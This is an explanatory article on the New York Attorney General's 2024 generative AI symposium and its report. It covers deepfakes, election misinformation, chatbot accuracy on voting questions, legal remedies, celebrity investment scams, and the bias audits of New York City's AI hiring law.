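# The New York Attorney General's April 2024 Symposium on Generative AI and Its Report

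## The symposium, its participants and its report

On 12 April 2024 the Attorney General of New York, Letitia James, held a private symposium on generative AI, which is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The symposium, titled "The Next Decade of Generative AI: Fostering Opportunities While Regulating Risks", took place at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus on Roosevelt Island in New York City. Academics, policymakers, advocates and industry representatives joined officials from James's office for a series of panel discussions, which the office summarised in a report published on 5 August 2024.

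The symposium followed the sudden spread of generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024) says the chatbot had about 100 million active users two months later. James's office wanted ideas for reducing the risks without driving the industry out of New York. NY1, a New York television news channel, reported that the symposium report would help state officials draft AI policy. NY1 mistakenly reported that the symposium took place on the Monday the report was released. The Asian American Bar Association of New York (AABANY), which sent two people to the event, gives the date as 12 April.

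Besides generative AI, speakers discussed automated decision-making, in which software makes or largely determines decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews or who receives a public benefit. Many of these tools don't generate content but score people by comparing them with patterns in past data. Employers and lenders used such tools well before ChatGPT.

Accounts of the symposium also use the words "deepfake" and "hallucination" for falsehoods that generative AI can produce. A deepfake is realistic but false audio, image or video that someone deliberately makes with AI, often to imitate a real person. Announcing a guide for voters a month after the report, the New York Attorney General (2024) described deepfakes that appear to show people saying things they never said. A hallucination is a false statement that a generative model produces as if it were fact, without anyone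 intending to deceive. For example, a chatbot on a government information line might give a false filing deadline, and the agency running it might not notice.

### What the Attorney General can do

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. The job usually includes bringing civil suits for the state, protecting consumers, issuing formal opinions to state agencies and proposing legislation, according to *What Attorneys General Do* by the National Association of Attorneys General.

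Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, reproduced in Justia's *NY Exec L § 63* (2025), gives the New York Attorney General one of the office's broadest powers over businesses. It applies when a person or company commits repeated fraud or other illegal acts in the course of business. The office can issue subpoenas and establish the facts, then ask the state Supreme Court, a trial court in New York, for an order that stops the conduct and makes the business pay restitution and damages. Conduct counts as "repeated" if it affects more than one person, and "fraud" includes deception, concealment and unconscionable contract terms.

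The office can also settle instead of suing, by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance", in which a business promises to stop a practice that breaks the law. If the business breaks the promise, the breach counts in a later lawsuit as prima facie proof of a violation, meaning proof that stands unless the business rebuts it.

The Attorney General cannot pass laws. The state constitution gives that power to the Senate and the Assembly, as the New York State Senate's *Legislative power* (2014) shows. James can sue a company whose AI product breaks an existing statute, but to get a new one, such as a requirement to label AI-generated images, she has to persuade both chambers to pass it. Her office has long done work that supports such requests. An archived page of its website, the New York Attorney General's *Internet Bureau*, lists drafting legislation and issuing reports on emerging technology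 among that bureau's jobs.

### What kind of document the report is

The August 2024 report is part of this preparatory work and is not legally binding. The office based it on a discussion among guests, not on an investigation under section 63(12), and it is neither a regulation nor one of the formal opinions that attorneys general give to agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NYAG Report on Next Decade of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of technology policy, lists it as an "adopted" instrument under design and testing standards. That label is misleading because the report summarizes a discussion and sets no standard for developers to meet.

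CoinGeek, a news site about blockchain technology, published the fullest press account of the report, with long quotations. The office reported that speakers disagreed on the largest question, how government should regulate AI, and it did not take a side. It wrote that it was "actively monitoring the effectiveness of different regulatory frameworks" and would continue to listen and learn. James made the bolder claim that the symposium had helped experts to "generate real plans and next steps", but the press accounts of the report describe no draft bill, timetable or planned lawsuit. More concrete steps came later, including the dedicated AI enforcement unit covered in *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

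Other bodies produced firmer documents in 2024. Six days before the symposium, a task force of the New York State Bar Association (2024) presented a report on AI to the association's governing body, the House of Delegates. The report lists the task force's 16 members and makes four principal recommendations. One is to prioritize educating judges, lawyers and regulators over new legislation, so that they can apply existing law to AI. The task force also stated that the views in the report were its own until the House of Delegates adopted them.

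Washington State went further than New York. Its attorney general asked the legislature to create an AI task force by statute, with 19 seats for specified agencies and interests. The members, whose names and employers are public, include people from Microsoft, Salesforce, the American Civil Liberties Union and the state labor council. On 16 December 2024 the task force voted to approve its first recommendation, a specific change to the state's law on child sexual abuse material, and the Washington Attorney General's Office printed the voting record as an appendix.

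James's office chose a one-day private event, which is quick to organise. People may also speak more frankly when nobody is keeping a public record, but later readers cannot check the summary against what was said.

### Who took part

No press or attendee account lists all the speakers. The best evidence is Legal Newsline's *New York AG issues report on generative AI's benefits and risks* (2024), which carried statements from two academics and two state senators. All four commented around the time of the report's release, four months after the event, and praise for the symposium does not prove that a person spoke at it. Legal Newsline mentions participation only for State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal.

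Hoylman-Sigal credited James with "leading the way" on the risks of generative AI. He added that after the symposium he had fought successfully for a bill protecting fashion models from unauthorised digital replicas, but he did not say whether the discussion had influenced the bill. Only his statement, of the four, mentions specific legislation.

The other senator, Kristen Gonzalez, said that the AI technologies spreading around us "need further review", and thanked James for hosting the event. The New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Holds Legislative Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies her as chair of the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology, which makes her one of the people the Attorney General would most need to persuade. She later introduced a broad AI bill, the subject of Pluribus News' *Kristen Gonzalez, on her sweeping N.Y. AI regulation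 bill*.

Greg Morrisett is the dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, where the symposium took place. He believes regulation should help spread the benefits of AI widely and fairly while protecting people, their data and their privacy. He discussed the report on the radio on 13 August 2024, in Capitol Pressroom's *Balancing the risk and reward of artificial intelligence* (2024).

Catherine Sharkey holds a chair in regulatory law and policy at New York University School of Law. *Catherine Sharkey*, a speaker biography hosted by Seton Hall University's law school, describes her as a leading authority on torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue), products liability and federal agencies' use of AI. That expertise bears closely on whether existing law can deal with harm from AI, but her published remarks are much more general. She said that AI offers great opportunities, called for "serious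 conversations now" and commended James for organising the event.

Three more people certainly attended, but as guests: Benjamin Hsing, then president-elect of the Asian American Bar Association of New York; Yang Chen, its executive director; and Patrick Vergara, chief operating officer of Norm Ai, a company that sells AI software for regulatory compliance. Neither organisation describes its representatives as speakers.

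### How the discussion ran

Norm Ai's *The Next Decade of Generative AI* gives the clearest outline of the day. The panels began with what sets generative AI apart from other AI and how it might improve people's lives, then moved to concerns about its rapid development. Speakers next debated whether existing laws were adequate, and government officials described their policy initiatives. The last sessions covered future legal and regulatory options. Norm Ai also recalls panelists stressing the need for strong compliance frameworks. This may well be accurate, but the company sells compliance software and so has an interest in emphasizing the point.

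The two attendee accounts differ a little on who spoke. Norm Ai lists legal scholars, industry leaders and government officials, while AABANY noted that many of the panelists were academics and that a future symposium would bring in the business sector. Both accounts can be true, and CoinGeek also mentions industry representatives. Still, if the organisers saw the need for a separate business session, they probably thought companies had contributed too little to the first one. CoinGeek describes the August report as the product of the April event alone, so there is no sign that a business session contributed to it.

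The dominance of academics affects how far a reader can rely on the report, and the effect depends on the subject. Academics who study bias or liability have less money at stake than the companies whose products they criticise, so their dominance may be a strength on those topics. They are less able than those companies to say what a safeguard would cost or what records a developer already keeps. A lawmaker could reasonably use the report as a guide to which harms worried informed people in the spring of 2024, but it is much weaker evidence that a given remedy would work or that industry would accept it.

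The office also often attributed opinions to unnamed "speakers". In the passages that CoinGeek quotes, "a government official" outlines uses of AI in public administration, but neither the official's name nor agency is given. Werner (2024), in *NY Attorney General Unveils Key Findings from Generative AI Symposium*, likewise credits an example about cancer screening to "one speaker". "Speakers noted" could mean two people or most of the panel. Readers therefore cannot connect most of the views in the report to a person, and attributing any particular passage to Morrisett or Sharkey would be a guess. They also cannot tell whether a claim about medicine came from a doctor, a lawyer or a vendor.

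### The attorneys general's panels of December 2023

Other attorneys general had convened experts on this subject before James. Four months earlier, the National Association of Attorneys General, the forum for the chief legal officers of the states and territories, had made AI the central topic of its annual Capital Forum. The association's account of the event names the attorneys general who moderated, and James is not among them. Like the New York report, it does not name the expert panelists.

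Matt Platkin of New Jersey and Brenna Bird of Iowa led a session on government's own use of AI. Panelists said many agencies already had chatbots and tools for sorting documents. They said AI could help attorneys general in particular with discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, by searching the files and flagging those that legal privilege protects. They advised agencies to write rules for AI before buying it.

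Andrea Campbell of Massachusetts and John Formella of New Hampshire then discussed protecting the public. Their panelists argued that attorneys general already had many of the tools they needed, and that state laws on privacy, deceptive business practices and antitrust should in many ways count as AI statutes. They also raised stronger measures, such as a licensing system for AI and "algorithmic disgorgement", a Federal Trade Commission remedy that forces a company to delete models built from improperly obtained data. The final session, with Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Raúl Torrez of New Mexico, covered a letter in which 54 states and territories urged Congress to set up an expert commission on AI and child sexual abuse material.

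State attorneys general were already familiar with much of what New York's panels covered. According to Legal Newsline, the April panelists also saw existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data security as tools against harm from AI. The overlap suggests that this view was common among people advising state enforcers at the time, though the same experts may have advised at both events. New York added a report devoted to the subject and gave more attention to healthcare.

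### The benefits discussed

Most of the hopeful examples came from healthcare. The office wrote that AI tools had already made medical scans faster and cheaper, and could flag urgent images for a doctor to review first. Werner reports that one speaker described a tool that checks mammograms for abnormalities that may indicate a risk of cancer up to five years ahead. Participants also mentioned drug discovery, tracking public health trends and personalised treatment, and hoped that giving routine paperwork to AI would relieve physician burnout. For government, the unnamed official suggested using generative AI to calculate tax liability, write public education materials and produce code. Chatbots could answer simple questions on non-emergency phone lines and leave complicated ones to staff, while automatic translation could let agencies and businesses reach people in their own languages. The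 press accounts give no error rates or trial results for any of these uses, so the uses are better read as possibilities than as proven gains. Speakers also noted that AI transcription services did not yet cover a broad range of languages or accents, and that minority groups were underrepresented in the clinical data behind personalised treatment.

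## False information, deepfakes and fraud

Speakers praised chatbots for answering simple questions, but chatbots can also get those answers wrong. CoinGeek's account of the report mentions this risk alongside deliberate deepfakes. The Attorney General's office was also receiving complaints about scams that use fake videos. These harms have different victims and culprits, so a law that works against one may do nothing about another.

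### Mistakes, misinformation and scams

A chatbot's mistake unintentionally deceives the person who asked the question. Hallucinations arise because a generative model produces text that is likely given its training data, and likely text can be false. Flawed data causes a different error, often called "garbage in, garbage out", in which the model repeats something that was already wrong or out of date. Any fault lies in carelessness, such as a developer releasing an unreliable product or an agency putting it on a help line without checking its answers. The harm depends on the question. For example, someone who is given the wrong registration deadline can lose the chance to vote.

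Deliberate misinformation deceives an audience and often harms the person it imitates. City & State's *State AG warns of AI-driven election misinformation* (2024) describes two such cases from New York politics that year. A suspected deepfake recording seemed to show Keith Wright, the chair of the Manhattan Democrats, making rude comments about an Assembly member, and a deepfake image put another Assembly member, Alex Bores, in a prison jumpsuit. The maker of a fake is at fault, although people who believe it may do much to spread it. It is hard to put a dollar value on what victims lose, such as a reputation or a vote.

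Financial fraud takes a specific sum from a particular person, and the scammer is clearly to blame. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set scams aside in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reasoned that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, whereas political falsehoods mostly persuade people who already agree with them. Scams also need different remedies, such as platforms finding and removing networks of scammers.

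### What defamation and fraud law can reach

The office wrote that defamation and fraud law "provide some recourse but do not address the full scope of the problem", especially as deepfakes become more realistic and harder to detect. Whether the office is right depends on what a plaintiff has to prove.

The law firm Meyer, Suozzi, English & Klein quotes the test for fraud used by New York's highest court. The defendant must have misrepresented or left out a material fact, known that the statement was false, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must have justifiably relied on it and suffered an injury.

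A defamation claim requires a false statement that tends to expose a person to contempt, ridicule or disgrace, according to an appellate decision reproduced in CounselStack's *Whelan v. Cuomo*. The defendant must have published the statement to someone else without a legal privilege and been at least negligent. The statement must also have caused a specific loss or be of a kind that the law presumes to be harmful. If the falsehood concerns a public official's official conduct, the official must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, as New York Appellate Digest's *Defamation Criteria for a Public Figure Described* explains.

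If someone clones a county election commissioner's voice and phones voters with a false polling date, the voters cannot sue for defamation, because a wrong date doesn't damage their reputations. The commissioner might be able to sue by arguing that the recording makes her look dishonest or incompetent, and malice would be easy to prove because the caller knew the voice was fake. The voters have a stronger claim for fraud, since the caller knowingly lied and wanted them to act on the lie. But each voter would have to show that they reasonably believed the call and lost something as a result, and fraud damages normally compensate for lost money.

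In a similar case, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent voters a robocall two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. The call imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November. Three recipients and the League of Women Voters sued Kramer in federal court. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three recipients had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. A fraud claim would have failed because none of them relied on the message. The plaintiffs instead sued under the federal Voting Rights Act, which forbids even an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters, and under federal and state laws on automated and political calls.

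The voters won $7,500 each in November 2025, and the judge banned Kramer from doing the same thing again anywhere in the country. The judgment is a weak precedent because Kramer never appeared to contest the claims, and the court assumed without deciding that private citizens can sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) rests on a law against falsifying caller identification, which would also have applied if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he was refusing to pay either the voters or the fine.

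New York's own law for such calls, Section 17-212 of the Election Law, forbids deception that affects people's right to vote, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibition against voter intimidation, deception or obstruction* (2024). Courts can award damages or order extra time to cast a ballot, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Election Law Section 17-212* (2024). Extra time is the better remedy because it gives voters back the chance to vote, but a court would have to grant it within days, and the judgment against Kramer came 22 months after the primary.

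Fraud law fits a fake celebrity advertisement for an investment well. The scammer invents an endorsement to get money, and the victim believes it, pays and loses the money. The main legal difficulty is justifiable reliance, because a defendant could argue that a sensible investor would have checked before paying a stranger. In practice, finding the scammer is probably harder. The celebrity has a weaker claim for defamation, because recommending an investment is not disgraceful in itself, though promoting a swindle may be.

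Neither claim covers a chatbot's misstatement of a registration deadline. The error harms nobody's reputation, and the company neither knew that the answer was false nor wanted anyone to miss the deadline. The Election Law may not help either, because an honest error is hard to describe as deception. That leaves consumer protection law, chiefly Section 349 of New York's General Business Law. Defamation law can cover some other chatbot errors. In April 2024 City & State found that Meta's chatbot had falsely claimed that several state lawmakers had been accused of sexual misconduct. Such a statement plainly damages a reputation. But if the accusation concerned their conduct in office, the lawmakers would have to prove actual malice, which is difficult when nobody at the company wrote or read the statement.

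The office was therefore right that fraud and defamation claims leave a gap, but the realism of the fakes explains only part of it. More realistic fakes fool more people and may be harder to trace, but they also make it easier for a victim to show that believing them was reasonable. In the two voting cases, the gap exists because fraud and defamation law mainly protect money and reputation, so it would exist even if the fakes were crude. Election and telephone laws already fill some of the gap.

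### Did false content overwhelm the 2024 election?

Speakers expected misinformation to be a major concern before the November 2024 general election. According to the report, bad actors might create "a deluge of misinformation that cannot be adequately factchecked in time".

Most available evidence suggests this did not happen. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reported Meta's finding that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated around that year's major elections worldwide. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and the figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine, but other reviews reached similar conclusions. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the campaign's final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal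 hurricane relief.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world, collected by the magazine *WIRED*, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or video editor, which never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation, because falsehoods were already cheap to make and the hard part is getting people to see and believe them.

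AI content was common on some platforms. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) classed about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts in posts about the election from July to September 2024 as AI-generated. About a tenth of the users who shared such images accounted for 80% of them. These figures don't measure deception, because they include obvious jokes as well as forgeries. The text figure is also uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human-written post in a hundred would produce most of that 1.4%.

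In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) accept that the worst predictions did not come true but think it is too early to dismiss the problem. Their team at New York University tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI in political communication and found only 71 examples. Campaign consultants submitted very few, and the advertising archives run by Meta and Google could not be filtered for AI labels. The small number may reflect poor access to data as much as a lack of fakes. None of this research measured how quickly fact-checkers work, so the speakers' worry about speed remains untested.

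The 2024 result is also a poor guide to later elections. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* described political deepfakes as much more common, and noted that most state laws on them only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

### The voter guide and the chatbot test

James's office responded to the election risk mainly with advice. In its guide of 5 September 2024, the office told voters to distrust sensational or emotionally charged content, to look for anything unnatural in it, and not to share material they suspected was fake. It also warned that software for detecting AI content is not always accurate, according to Legal Newsline's *New York AG releases guide against AI-generated election misinformation*. The New York Attorney General explained that voters could send the office a copy of misleading content through its complaint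 form. False claims about when, where and how to vote were a particular concern.

Werner reports that speakers at the symposium wanted the public to learn more about AI, and the guide was in keeping with that aim. But its advice to look for unnatural details loses value as fakes improve, which the office's report had predicted a month earlier. The advice to check official sources should stay useful longer because it works however good the fake is.

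In the guide, the office also told voters not to rely on chatbots for election information. It then tested some chatbots and published the results in a consumer alert on 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election (*AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*, Long Island Life & Politics; *AI chatbots aren't reliable for voting information, government officials warn*, CNBC via NBC Miami).

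The office had tested several chatbots with sample questions about voting and found that they "frequently" gave inaccurate answers. Some gave a wrong registration deadline, which could have convinced people who still had time to register that they were too late. One said that voters in Kings County, which is Brooklyn, could vote early at any early voting site in the county. New York City assigns each voter a specific site, though voters elsewhere in the state can generally use any site in their county. The chatbot had apparently applied the rule for the rest of the state to Brooklyn, and a voter would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

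The alert was a reasonable warning, but it is of little use as a measurement because the office did not name the chatbots or say how many questions it asked and how many answers were wrong. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, had published more useful figures that July. It asked chatbots from five companies 77 election questions, and more than a third of the answers included incorrect information.

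Researchers ran larger tests before the 2026 midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes one commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The test put questions from popular Google searches to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. These figures were interim, and the nonprofit planned to publish its full methodology with the final report.

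A separate test found a similar overall rate. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models in June 2026 about voting in ten states, not including New York. They judged 12% of the English answers to be outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% left out something a voter would need. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or inaccurate. They chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the rates may be higher than they would be nationwide. CyberScoop described another study in which two models made no clear errors in 2026 tests covering three states, though ChatGPT usually gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor.

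Based on these numbers, chatbots seem to have improved since 2024, when the Center for Democracy & Technology found errors in more than a third of answers, but the tests used different questions and standards. The office's advice still holds because even at 5.9%, about one answer in 17 could mislead a voter, and voters can look up the correct rule on an official website for free.

### Celebrity investment scams

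On 29 August 2024, after its symposium report and before the voter guide, the New York Attorney General (2024) warned investors about deepfakes of celebrities such as Elon Musk and Warren Buffett. Scammers alter the voice and mouth movements in a real video so that the celebrity seems to recommend an investment, often in cryptocurrency, then run it as an advertisement or a fake livestream.

After a deepfake attracts a victim, the scammers move the conversation to an encrypted messaging service and persuade the victim to make a first payment. A fake website then shows the investment growing, which encourages further payments, sometimes totalling hundreds of thousands of dollars. When victims try to withdraw their money, the scammers refuse or demand extra fees and "taxes", and eventually disappear. Some victims then lose more money to services that offer to recover their losses.

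The office issued the alert in response to complaints from New Yorkers. It said such videos were expected to fuel billions of dollars in fraud every year, but did not publish a total for New York. It asked people to report the videos to the police and to social media platforms, and announced no lawsuit. Digital scams are now among the stated priorities of the ASSET Unit, the AI enforcement team that James announced in November 2026.

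### Laws on digital copies of people

Some New York laws deal with AI imitations more directly. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal mentioned a bill for fashion models in Legal Newsline without naming it. This was probably the Fashion Workers Act, which he sponsored with Assembly Member Karines Reyes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 21 December 2024, according to the law firm Wigdor, and it took effect on 19 June 2025.

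Most of the Fashion Workers Act regulates the agencies that manage models, for example by capping their commission at 20%. It also covers digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses of real people. An agency may not create or alter a model's replica without clear written consent, separate from its contract to represent the model. A power of attorney cannot cover a replica either, according to GALA's *The Future of Fashion*. These rules stop an agency from including this permission in a long contract that a young model needs to sign to get work. Advertisers that hire models also need clear consent, as Davis+Gilbert's *The Future of Fashion* (2025) explains. A related law, signed eight days before the act, requires separate and explicit consent to digital replicas in performers' contracts, according to Mondaq's *The Future of Fashion*.

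Consent protects the person whose likeness a company copies, but not the audience, who may still mistake a replica for a photograph. It is also irrelevant when the AI figure is not based on anyone. New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act deals with that case by requiring advertisers to disclose that they have used AI in place of human performers. The free speech objection is that the state is forcing advertisers to say something they would rather not. The usual reply is that the US Supreme Court, in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), let states require plain factual disclosures in advertising to prevent deception. That reply is strongest where the performer's body is evidence about the product, as when a coat fits an AI-generated model perfectly but may never have been on a real person. It is weaker for an insurance advertisement, where an invented face misleads nobody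 about the policy.

*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* notes that the state can also act against the harmful distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Disclosure would not solve this problem, because an image labelled as fake can still humiliate the person it depicts. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think the alarm about election deepfakes is overdone, list non-consensual images among the real dangers of AI. Critics object on free speech grounds that such a law restricts expression because of its content, even when no viewer is deceived. Defenders answer that it protects privacy and consent. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted a privacy argument in *People v. Austin* (2019), when it upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. That reasoning is harder to apply to an invented image, which reveals no private fact about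 the person, so a defence of the AI rule has to rest more on harm to the person's dignity and reputation.

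## Biased decisions and the privacy of personal data

Job applicants rejected by software may never learn that the employer used it. Speakers at the symposium praised AI for speeding up the review of job applications, according to CoinGeek. They also warned of algorithmic bias, in which a tool's outputs systematically disadvantage a group of people.

### How a hiring tool learns bias

The office wrote that algorithms trained on past hiring data "can amplify human biases reflected in past hiring decisions". Siudika (2021), in *Will Artificial Intelligence End Employment Bias*, explains how this happens. A developer gives the software records of past employees who performed well in a role, and the software builds a profile of the ideal candidate from the characteristics they share. If a company hired few Black men for its IT jobs, few of them appear among its high performers, whatever their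 ability, so the profile mostly describes white men. The software then favours applicants who resemble the profile. If the employer follows its recommendations, the next set of records will be just as lopsided, and retraining the software on them will reinforce the pattern.

Deleting race and sex from the records doesn't reliably solve the problem, because other data can stand in for them. In the New York State Senate's *Hearing Report* (2026), Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, describes a jobs programme for low-income communities. Its data showed that some applicants were late to work, so the algorithm favoured people who lived near the office. This unintentionally excluded residents of outer boroughs such as Queens and the Bronx, including many of the people the programme was meant to help.

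The usual measure of such a disadvantage is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 from the first and 30 from the second. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this "merely a rule of thumb".

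The ratio shows that members of the second group advanced at 60% of the first group's rate. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. If the tool had advanced five of ten applicants from the first group and three of ten from the second, the ratio would also be 0.6, but chance could easily explain it. The ratio doesn't show why the gap exists, whether the two groups were equally qualified, or whether human recruiters would have done better. It also doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law, because an employer can defend a selection method by proving that it is related to the job.

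### Should people assume that AI tools discriminate?

One speaker at the symposium said it is best to assume that AI tools "discriminate by default". CoinGeek does not give the speaker's full reasoning, but the office's surrounding discussion suggests an argument like this:

1. Many AI tools learn from records of past decisions.
2. Past decisions in areas such as hiring often put some groups at a disadvantage.
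3. A tool that learns from such records tends to repeat the disadvantage unless someone finds and corrects it.
4. Applicants and regulators usually cannot tell whether anyone has done so.
5. Therefore, people should assume that a tool discriminates until someone shows that it does not.

One objection is that human decisions may be worse. Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City, a business group, told the New York State Senate that human bias is often implicit and unrecorded, whereas a company can document what an AI tool receives and produces, then correct it. This is a good reason to prefer a well-tested tool to an unexamined manager. The argument is weaker for an untested tool, which may reproduce the manager's bias. A popular tool can also repeat the same error at every company that buys it, whereas a prejudiced manager affects one workplace. However, fixing the tool can help all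 of those companies at once.

A second objection is that auditors can test tools, so nobody has to assume the worst. But a good test could overturn the speaker's assumption, so the disagreement is about whether the available tests are good enough.

The third objection, that a presumption is not evidence about a particular tool, is stronger. Some tools, such as one that scores a typing test, never learn from hiring decisions, and some developers correct the bias they find. A general tendency cannot prove that a specific product harmed a specific applicant. A presumption can only determine who has to produce the evidence, and there is a reasonable case for requiring the company to do so, since it has the data. The speaker's advice therefore makes sense for an employer deciding whether to demand test results before buying a tool, but it is a much weaker basis for holding a company liable.

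### Why bias is hard to prove

Federal law allows some discrimination claims without proof of intent. Harris Beach Murtha's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* describes these "disparate impact" claims, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

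A rejected applicant sees only their own result, but needs figures for everyone who applied to show a pattern of bias. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the Senate hearing that New Yorkers often do not know whether AI played any part in decisions about their jobs or housing.

Werner reports that symposium speakers worried about "black-box" algorithms, whose decision-making is hard to inspect. Generative models can be opaque even to the people who built them, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). This makes it hard to identify which piece of information caused a gap and to design a fairer alternative, but it does not prevent anyone with access to the tool from measuring the gap. The New York University computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told the hearing that scientists can test whether an AI system works without understanding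 its internals, much as they test drugs.

A lawsuit can force companies to hand over the necessary records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the court let plaintiffs argue that Workday, which supplies hiring software, acted as an "agent" of the employers that used it. The court also conditionally allowed age discrimination claims to proceed as a group. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

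### What New York City's bias audits have achieved

New York City tried to make some of this evidence public without a lawsuit. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

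The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that treats a score as one of several equal factors can decide that the law does not apply.

The audits report selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. They do not have to cover age or disability, so an audit could miss the kind of bias alleged against Workday. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the hypothetical example could publish its ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

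For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this measure can underestimate bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, two groups of 100 applicants might each have 50 people above the median, a perfect ratio of 1, while the first group takes all of the top 20 places. An employer that interviews only the top 20 would then interview nobody from the second group.

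Missing data can also hide a gap. Suppose an audit finds that a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and only five advanced, the rate for women would be 45 of 150, or 0.3, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way.

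Employers published only 19 audits in the first six months, according to a count cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). After searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of that software falls under the law. Because employers judge for themselves whether a tool is covered, a missing audit does not prove a violation. Wright and colleagues named *Null Compliance* (2024) after this problem.

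Most of the published ratios look good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the ratios in Wright's smaller sample were above 0.8. But employers with poor results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the published audits may not be typical. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study that found tools can pass audits while discriminating by race and role. Combining figures for several jobs can hide a gap in one of them.

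Enforcement has been poor. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system "ineffective". Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper notes that the department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

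The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. So far, Local Law 144 has given researchers useful statistics and candidates a right to notice, but the published audits cannot show whether the law has made hiring fairer.

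### Health data and human responsibility

The symposium's main privacy example came from healthcare, where speakers also saw some of AI's greatest benefits. CoinGeek quotes the Attorney General's office's warning that patients may not understand what AI tools collect, "especially when such tools are continuously running in their hospital rooms or even homes".

Informed consent is harder to give when a device collects data continuously. A patient who agrees to a blood test knows roughly what the laboratory will learn, but one who accepts a microphone or movement sensor on admission cannot predict what it will record over the next week. The device may also record visitors, a roommate or a nurse who never agreed to it, or the whole family if it is used at home.

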